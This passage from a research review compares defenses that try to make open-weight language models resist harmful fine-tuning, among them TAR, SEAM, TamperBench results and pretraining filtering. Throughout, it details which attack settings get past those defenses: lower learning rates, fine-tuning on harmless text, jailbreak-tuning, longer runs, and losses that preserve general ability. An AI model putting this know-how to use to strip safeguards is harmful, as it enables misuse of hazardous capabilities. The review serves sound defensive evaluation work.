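The tests in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* show a similar dependence on step size, across four learning rates that span a tenfold range. At the weakest setting of the defense, the attacked models scored 0.61 to 0.67 at all four rates. At a setting of 1,000, they scored 0.26 to 0.29 at three of the rates but still reached 0.45 at the lowest, where the score fell to 0.28 only at a setting of 5,000. The next learning rate up is five times as high, and a setting of 1,000 was enough there. This matches the bowl, in which a step five times shorter needs five times the curvature, but scores vary by about 0.15 between runs, so the exact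 factor could be chance. At a setting of a million, the models scored between 0.20 and 0.26 at all four rates. A strong enough setting can therefore cover the whole tested range, but the attacker can choose a learning rate outside it.

### Which explanation fits TAR

TAR's results against different attacks suggest that it obstructs the optimizer rather than removing the capability. The biology model withstood the learning rates used in training but failed at a lower one, a pattern also seen with gradient masking in image classifiers. However, the successful attacks trained on text about the forbidden subject, so they could in principle have retaught the knowledge. Qi and colleagues recovered the knowledge with harmless text, which is clearer evidence of obstruction because such text could hardly have taught the model the answers. Changing the prompt format also recovered much of the first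 TAR model's knowledge, but not the retrained model's.

The model's general ability after an attack also fits the view that TAR obstructs the optimizer. When an attack on TAR fails, the model also does poorly on other subjects, whereas in Tamirisa and colleagues' preliminary experiments, models with many of the other defenses kept their general knowledge through the attacks. If TAR had removed only biology knowledge, a model fine-tuned on biology text should still have known history and law, but the failed attacks seem to have broken the model more generally.

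The size of the attacker's loss is further evidence. Someone who knows no biology can still guess many of the words in a biology textbook, because most of them are ordinary English. Predicting tokens only from how often each one occurs would give a loss of very roughly 7. In the 1,000-step attack that Tamirisa and colleagues describe, the loss on biology text never fell below 7. So even after the attack, the model predicted biology text no better than token frequencies alone would, and much worse than a model that only lacked knowledge of biology.

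The loss probably went much higher at times, since the loss charts in the TAR paper have scales that run to 35 and 45, far above the 11.76 of uniform guessing. TAR's entropy loss trains the model toward uniform guessing, so anything higher is a side effect of the attack on these weights. A model can only do worse than uniform guessing by being confidently wrong. Missing knowledge doesn't explain that, but unstable training does, and Qi and colleagues saw the loss jump in the first few steps of two attacks.

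The benign fine-tuning test seems to be evidence that the capability was removed. Fine-tuning on economics texts raised the biology model's score by five points on economics but by only two on the forbidden questions.

This is weaker evidence than it looks. Tamirisa and colleagues ran the economics test at the same low learning rate at which attacks with forbidden biology text restored the score to 60% and 61%. In the bowl analogy, steps that short avoid the obstacle, so harmless fine-tuning would be expected to work even if the defense only obstructs the optimizer. Economics is also far from biology, and an obstructed model may need text on a related subject before the knowledge returns. The result fits both explanations, and repeating the test with harmless biology text at the same learning rate would distinguish them much better.

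The effect on users who fine-tune at ordinary learning rates is also unclear. Two of the 26 test attacks on the biology model used only harmless text at such rates, and both left the model's score on forbidden knowledge at 24%. If its general knowledge collapsed in these two runs, as it did in other failed attacks, a user could ruin the model by fine-tuning it on harmless data. Tamirisa and colleagues warn only about data that contain some forbidden material. The general-knowledge scores for the two runs would show whether that warning is too narrow.

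The evidence suggests that TAR resists fine-tuning mostly by obstructing the optimizer. It may also have removed some of the capability, but we can explain all of these test results without assuming so.

### SEAM: a model built to break under harmful training

If attacked TAR models lose their general ability, a developer could try to cause that loss on purpose. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, describe a defense called SEAM, which aims to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general ability. They argue that earlier defenses make attacks harder but leave the model trainable on harmful data, so an attacker can eventually succeed with a higher learning rate or more examples.

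SEAM doesn't simulate a fine-tuning run. It works on two gradients at the current weights. One, $g_h$, is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, which the attacker will follow. The other, $g_b$, is the gradient of the loss on ordinary instructions and answers. The defender adds the cosine similarity of the two to the training loss:

$$c(\theta) = \frac{g_h\cdot g_b}{\lVert g_h\rVert\,\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

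Minimizing $c$ pushes the gradients $g_h$ and $g_b$ towards opposite directions, where $c=-1$. A small attack step changes the weights by $-\eta g_h$, so it changes the loss on ordinary text by about $-\eta\,g_h\cdot g_b$. When $c$ is negative, this loss increases, so each step towards harmful answers also weakens the model's general ability to answer.

To minimize $c$, the defender needs its gradient. Write $\hat g$ for a gradient scaled to length 1. Then

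$$\nabla c = \frac{H_h\,(\hat g_b - c\,\hat g_h)}{\lVert g_h\rVert} + \frac{H_b\,(\hat g_h - c\,\hat g_b)}{\lVert g_b\rVert}$$

where $H_h$ and $H_b$ are the Hessians of the two losses. Each bracket is the part of one gradient's direction that is perpendicular to the other gradient. Wang and colleagues estimate each Hessian product from two gradients taken a short distance apart, so a full estimate takes four gradients. They prove that the error is roughly proportional to the distance, but a distance that is too short causes numerical trouble. They settled on 0.001. Both a thousandth of that and ten times as much either damaged the model before any attack or weakened the self-destruction.

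The loss has two other terms. One raises the loss on harmful answers, so that the attacker has to take more steps and does more damage to the model. The other trains the model to refuse harmful requests, using refusals that GPT-4o wrote. Without the refusal term, general ability fell almost to the level of guessing before anyone attacked the model. Attacks no longer damaged general ability when the coupling term was removed, so the coupling term causes the collapse. It also roughly triples the training time.

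Wang and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B with 1,000 harmful examples at five learning rates, repeating each attack with 20 random seeds. They measured harmfulness as a classifier's average score for the model's answers, and general ability as the average score on four multiple-choice tests, where guessing would score around 25%. Before the attack, the undefended model scored 51.6% on general ability and the defended model scored 50.8%.

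| Learning rate, as a multiple of the lowest | Harmfulness, no defense | Harmfulness, SEAM | General ability, no defense | General ability, SEAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.3% | 2.6% | 51.7% | 47.9% |
| 2.5 | 77.5% | 3.1% | 50.6% | 42.7% |
| 4 | 80.4% | 5.5% | 49.7% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 78.8% | 0.2% | 49.8% | 25.8% |
| 10 | 79.5% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 26.6% |

In the paper's sample answers, the defended model still refuses after an attack at the second learning rate, but after one at the fourth it writes strings of unconnected words and punctuation. The paper also reports that the ruined model is extremely hard to restore. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the attacker can start again from another copy of the weights.

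SEAM interferes less with harmless fine-tuning than TAR does. The defended model learned four harmless tasks about as well as the original model. For example, it scored 94.4% on classifying film reviews, against 94.0% for the original, and 17.3% on school mathematics, against 18.8%. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned it on 2,000 prompts that sound sensitive but are harmless, which is a harder test than fine-tuning on economics. Its general ability score rose from 50.8% to 52.4%, and the share of safe prompts it wrongly refused fell from 16% to 8%. It still refused 98% of unsafe prompts.

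Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if its harmfulness is above 10% and its general ability is above 30%, and they report that none of the attacks in their main set achieved this. But by the same standard, attacks compromised the defended Llama-3-8B at one learning rate (12.6% harmfulness and 35.5% general ability) and the smaller Llama-3-3B at one learning rate (17.5% and 40.4%). The weakest attack in a test that used kinds of harmful content SEAM had not trained against also compromised the defended model (11.7% and 49.7%). These breaches are small, since the undefended Llama-3 models had harmfulness scores near 80% at the learning rates where the Llama-3 attacks succeeded.

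The more serious case is an attacker who also tries to protect the model's general ability. Some small steps lower both losses unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions ($c=-1$). Along the direction halfway between the two downhill directions, each loss falls $\sqrt{(1+c)/2}$ times as fast as it would if the attacker minimized it alone. At $c=-0.9$, that is 22% of the speed, so the attack is slower but doesn't destroy the model's general ability.

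Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a loss on harmless data to the attack and increasing its weight. Harmfulness rose from 3.1% to 9.4% and general ability from 42.7% to 44.6%. Both were highest at the largest weight tried, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would keep rising. Three of the harmfulness scores are identical to the decimal to scores from a different attack, which mixed harmful examples into harmless data. This may be a coincidence or a copying error. Wang and colleagues leave stronger attacks of this kind to future work.

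CTRAP, another self-destruction defense, held up poorly when Zloczower and colleagues attacked it. On one model at their highest learning rate, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501, so the attacker still got a harmful model that worked. Zloczower and colleagues did not test SEAM.

### Looking at the gradients inside defended models

An interpretability test could in principle show directly whether a defense removed a capability or only obstructed the optimizer, by checking whether the knowledge is still represented in the model. Wang and colleagues instead examined the gradients of several defended models. They computed gradients for one matrix in a middle layer on 100 batches of harmful text and 100 of ordinary text, then plotted them in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies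 most.

In the undefended model, the gradients from harmful and ordinary text overlapped. They were somewhat better separated in a model trained with Booster. In a model trained with RepNoise, the harmful gradients were scattered at random, and in one trained with SEAM, the two groups pointed in opposite directions. Wang and colleagues think the overlap partly explains why even harmless fine-tuning can undo an ordinary model's safety training. That seems plausible, since a training step on one kind of text would then have a similar effect to a step on the other.

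The plots call for some caution because they show only the second and third directions of greatest variation. They omit the first because it separated the two kinds of text in every model, including the undefended one. A bigger limit here is that a gradient describes where training would push a model. Two models with the same knowledge can have very different gradients, as the rescaled two-weight model shows. The plots therefore help explain why SEAM obstructs an attacker, but they are not evidence that it removed anything.

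### Whether a higher cost is enough

Defenders can accept that a model may keep the capability and still think it worthwhile to obstruct the optimizer. Many people who might misuse a model have little skill, and they will try one standard recipe and give up when the loss explodes. Those who persist need more time and compute, and the delay gives others a chance to notice them or prepare. Tamirisa and colleagues claim, more modestly, that tamper resistance raises an adversary's initial costs but that adversaries can eventually get around it, so it should supplement other measures.

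Qi and colleagues accept that a defense could be valuable for raising the effort required of the average attacker, but note that it may still give no security in the worst case. With open weights, a skilled attacker who strips the safeguard can upload the result, as people have already done with thousands of models, and everyone else then only needs to download it. The relevant measure is therefore the effort that the most capable willing attacker needs to remove the safeguard once.

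Published copies undermine removal as well, since someone could teach the knowledge back and share that model. But the first attacker would need enough good text on the hazardous subject, and anyone who has that text needs the model less. Without it, the attacker cannot recover the knowledge from the weights. Against obstruction, the first attacker may need only harmless text and better training settings, which anyone can look up once another researcher has published them.

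## 2026: Longer fine-tuning runs and wider tests

Someone who holds a model's weights can keep training it for as long as they like, but researchers who propose a defense still mostly test it against fine-tuning runs of a preset length. In May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues ran the same attack on six defenses for 3,375 steps each and measured the models along the way.

### Six defenses under a longer attack

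Their survey of fifteen defenses includes MLAC and TAR, but none of the six they attacked simulates a fine-tuning run of many steps. Booster and CTRAP simulate a single harmful step, so the real attack was 3,375 times as long as the simulated one. The other four don't train against a simulated run. Vaccine and VAA train the model to keep refusing despite disturbances to its activations or weights. SAM-unlearning suppresses harmful answers in a way meant to survive small changes to the weights. SDD trains the model to answer harmful requests with fluent text about something else, in the hope that undoing this will damage its ability to follow instructions.

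Zloczower and colleagues applied each of the six defenses to Llama-2-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Zephyr-7B, producing 24 defended models. They fine-tuned each one with adapters for three passes over 9,000 harmful questions and answers, at three learning rates spanning a tenfold range. At 21 points in each of the 72 runs, they scored the model's harmfulness on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1 and its capability on four multiple-choice tests. They also attacked the undefended originals in the same way.

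The idea comes from work on image classifiers. In 2019 Nicholas Carlini and others advised anyone testing a defense to double the number of attack steps and check that the attack does no better, since few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

Harmfulness was higher at the end than at release in all 72 runs. The increase averaged 0.372 and ranged from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1, the defenses made almost no difference. At the highest learning rate, the six defended models finished with harmfulness between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model finished at 0.528. At the same rate, the Llama-2 model defended with Vaccine rose from 0.013 to 0.393 in harmfulness and from 0.451 to 0.537 in capability.

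The exception was VAA on Zephyr, where harmfulness never rose above 0.069 at any learning rate. But VAA also lowered Zephyr's capability score from 0.664 to 0.425 before any attack. On Qwen3, VAA behaved more like a self-destruction defense. Harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241, while capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, which is close to guessing.

The count of 72 out of 72 includes any run in which harmfulness ended above its starting point, even by 0.022. A run would also count if the defense never slowed the attack. In most of the defended runs, harmfulness rose during the first pass through the data, over the same range of training text as in the undefended model. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defenses mostly delay harmful fine-tuning.

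The curves could also mean that many of the defenses barely delayed this attack in the first place. The early measurements can't confirm or rule this out, because the learning rate was still rising then.

Each run used a single seed, although the re-evaluation of TAR had shown how much results can depend on the seed. The second and third passes repeated the same examples, so the experiment varied how long an attacker trains but not how much data they have.

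### Does resistance end where the simulated attack ends?

Zloczower and colleagues attribute the result to the limited range of attacks that each training objective covers. Continued fine-tuning takes the model outside the covered region or past the covered attack length, and nothing enforces the protection after release.

If that is right, a defense that simulates a longer attack should hold for longer. Tests of TAR and PATCHER at different simulated lengths showed that it does, up to a point.

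But resistance extended beyond the simulated attacks. TAR's plateau lasted about eight times as long as its simulated attacks, and Booster, which simulates one step, slowed harmful learning over 2,000 steps in its developers' tests. The explanation gives no way to calculate how far resistance will extend. It also doesn't explain why VAA protected Zephyr but did nothing useful for Llama-3.1.

A direct test would be to train one defense at several simulated attack lengths, then attack each version for several thousand steps. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the simulated length but stopped their attacks at 1,000 steps. Zloczower and colleagues ran attacks for several thousand steps, but on defenses that simulate one step or none.

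They also argue that a defender can't rely on out-training the attacker. In TAR, adding one step to the simulated attack requires the defender to compute 750 more steps, one for each round. If the plateau stays at eight times the simulated length, the model then resists eight more attack steps. The defender therefore computes about 94 steps for every extra step the attacker needs, and the attacker can take those steps by running the fine-tuning job longer.

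### TamperBench: a search for every model and attack

*TamperBench*, from February 2026, tests more kinds of attack rather than longer ones. It covers nine attacks and 21 models with up to eight billion weights. Eight of the attacks are fine-tuning runs. Some use harmful examples, in English or French, and others use harmless text. Three of the eight are forms of jailbreak-tuning, which trains on harmful examples whose prompts contain jailbreak-style wording. The ninth attack changes the model's internal representations while it runs, without changing its weights.

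For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, the framework tries 40 combinations of settings, with attack lengths of up to 1,024 steps. It keeps the combination that makes the model most harmful without lowering its score by more than a tenth on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Without this limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%, and a model that damaged would be of little use.

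For each of the 21 models, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74. One form of jailbreak-tuning was the most damaging attack on 14 of them. Harmless fine-tuning also raised harmfulness, but by less.

Five of the models were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct whose weights the defenses' developers had published. TAR was the only one of the five defenses that trains against simulated fine-tuning runs. Only TAR and CRL showed any improvement. CRL trains the model to group its representations of harmful prompts together.

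| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MMLU-Pro, before attack | Harmfulness, worst attack | Refusal rate after malicious attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 45% | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| CRL | 45% | 0.87 | about 0.1 |
| TAR | 18% | 0.76 | 0.38 |

TAR's advantage is real, because its attacked models still refused nearly four times as often as the undefended model's. (Scores here and in the longer-attack experiment aren't comparable, because different automatic judges produced them.) But guessing on MMLU-Pro gives 10%, so the TAR model had kept less than a quarter of the original's margin over guessing. Part of the loss comes from formatting. The model failed to give a letter in 22% of its answers, and its score rose to 24% when a language model graded what it had written. The other four defended models scored at least 40%. Attacks were allowed to lower capability by only a tenth of each model's own starting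 score, so a successful attack on TAR can yield a model that knows very little.

*TamperBench* also reimplemented seven defenses with the settings from their original papers and applied each to three models. TAR lowered average harmfulness across the malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. That may be because Tamirisa and colleagues had developed TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With Booster, the other defense that simulates an attack, average harmfulness was within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. The same was true of three methods that don't simulate attacks. Two more defenses ruined the Llama models' general ability, with MMLU-Pro scores of 7% to 9%, and still left them harmful after an attack.

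These results come from one group's reimplementations, and at least one of the failures wasn't caused by the defense, since ordinary fine-tuning on the same data did the same damage. To give the defenses a fairer test, the group searched for better settings for Booster and a version of TAR, tuning both against a weakened attack with at most 64 steps and only 2% harmful data. Against that attack, tuning lowered Booster's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. TAR's score fell from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Against the full-strength attack, every version of both defenses scored 0.82 or higher.

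This roughly matches what Zloczower and colleagues' explanation predicts, since the defenses worked against the attack they were tuned for and failed against a bigger one. But the two attacks differ in both length and the share of harmful data, so the result doesn't show which difference mattered.

The undefended models don't get safer with size. In a smaller experiment, Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after adapter attacks, compared with 0.83 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, compared with 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

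In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav reported in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attacks involving no fine-tuning also raised harmful output from models defended with TAR and SEAM. They then added such an attack to the training, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

### Hundreds of steps or thousands

*TamperBench* also repeats an observation by Casper and colleagues that papers proposing a defense often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while other researchers' tests find that the best methods resist several hundred. The TAR paper lowered its claim in the same way between its preprint and its final version.

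Part of the gap arises because many researchers run only short attacks. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compiled the longest attacks in ten earlier works that had tried to fine-tune models with at least a billion weights to gain or regain hazardous biology knowledge.

| Longest attack in the work | Number of works |
|---|---|
| 8 to 20 steps | 4 |
| 398 to 1,000 steps | 3 |
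| 1,470 to 3,000 steps | 3 |

The middle group includes Tamirisa and colleagues, with 500 steps, and Qi and colleagues, with 1,000. These are the lengths of the full runs, and a model's protection may have failed long before the end. The list excludes work on refusals.

A step isn't a fixed amount of training, either, so a claim that a model resists some number of steps should also state the amount of text. The 3,000-step attacks used one text per step, or about 3,000 texts in all. The attacks on TAR used up to 128 per step, or up to 64,000 texts in 500 steps. O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks for 10,000 steps with 16 texts each, or 160,000 texts. That is 20 times as many steps as in the TAR tests but only two and a half times as many texts, although their texts were also longer.

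### A model that never learned the subject

*Deep Ignorance*, from August 2025, is the obvious comparison for methods that train against simulated attacks. O'Brien and colleagues instead kept the hazardous text out of pre-training. They built several models that were never trained on material about biological weapons, which the previous section's comparison between lost and obstructed knowledge would need.

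The researchers first used a language model to extract 6,178 key terms from the WMDP forget set for biology, then flagged any document containing two or more of them. In the strictest version, they deleted every flagged document, about 8% of the pre-training text. In a milder version, a small classifier rechecked the flagged documents in the last stage of training, and those it classified as harmless were kept. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training. They then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens of filtered data, and one on unfiltered data for comparison.

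They attacked the models with up to 305 million tokens of forget-set text, updating all the weights in some runs and training adapters in others. They report that the filtered models resisted substantially for all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the post-training defenses used for comparison. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't bring the knowledge back at all, as expected if the knowledge isn't there, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, which Tamirisa and colleagues had tested under the name representation rerouting.

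O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparisons because it takes a lot of computation and is delicate, and because earlier tests had found that it damaged fluency and resisted fine-tuning poorly. So nobody has attacked TAR and a filtered model side by side, and the paper's claimed tenfold advantage for filtering is over circuit breaking. O'Brien and colleagues have published both the filtered and unfiltered models, so someone could train the unfiltered one with TAR and run the comparison.

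These models withstood about three thousand times as many tokens as Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models, which needed only about 0.1 million tokens of medical text to catch up with an unfiltered one. The most likely reason seems to be that the two groups measured different things, although the models also differed in size and subject. Glarou and Jaggi tracked how well the model predicted medical text in general, which can improve quickly as the model picks up vocabulary and style, whereas answering WMDP's questions requires particular facts.

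### What the multiple-choice score was hiding

O'Brien and colleagues found that many of WMDP's biology questions can be answered without knowing the biology, which affects most of the results on restricted knowledge. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on these questions, 21 points above guessing. Three language models could all answer 405 of the 1,273 questions from the four options alone. The table separates these from the other 868.

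| Model | All biology questions | Answerable from the options alone | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strict filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Milder filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 89.1% | 64.6% |

A competent model that has never read about the subject scores about 40% on the full test. TAR's biology model scored 28% before any attack and about 25% after most attacks. Lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain scores that low, because a model can still gain points from clues in the answer options. A score at chance suggests that the defense had disrupted the model's ability to handle biology questions at all, which fits the view that TAR blocks access to knowledge more than it removes it. The attacks on TAR that ended between 43% and 53% may therefore have recovered less knowledge than those scores imply.

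The same table shows a limit on what *Deep Ignorance* can establish. Its unfiltered model scores well below Llama because O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once it passed 50%. On the harder questions it scores only 18 points above guessing, which leaves little room to tell a resistant model from a recovered one.

### What filtering can't do

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models answered well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped this, but no model they tested withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned it and supplied the text. They point out that if the information is that easy to find, a person could read it without the model's help.

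Filtering also does much less for refusals. Of two smaller models by another group, one was trained without toxic and harmful text. This filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune into compliance than the unfiltered one, and it was easier to break with a few examples in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not for attitudes such as a willingness to help with harm. If so, it can replace TAR's knowledge restriction but not its refusal training.

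They went further and tried teaching a model false biology, using papers that another language model had rewritten to be wrong. This often raised its score on the hazardous questions, perhaps because the papers made it more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

The strict version of the filter also discards a lot of ordinary medicine, because its list of terms includes "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells". Tests found no loss of ability outside biology, but a developer who wants a model for hospitals would want to look more closely. Developers also have to choose the filter before pre-training starts, so a filtering mistake stays in the model until the next pre-training run, whereas TAR can be applied to an existing model.

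Even the 10,000-step attack needs little computing power, since it took about 17 hours on two GPUs. O'Brien and colleagues say that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect the main limit to be the training text, because good material on the hazardous subject takes expert work and is expensive to produce. They haven't measured how much of it an attacker would need or how good it would have to be.
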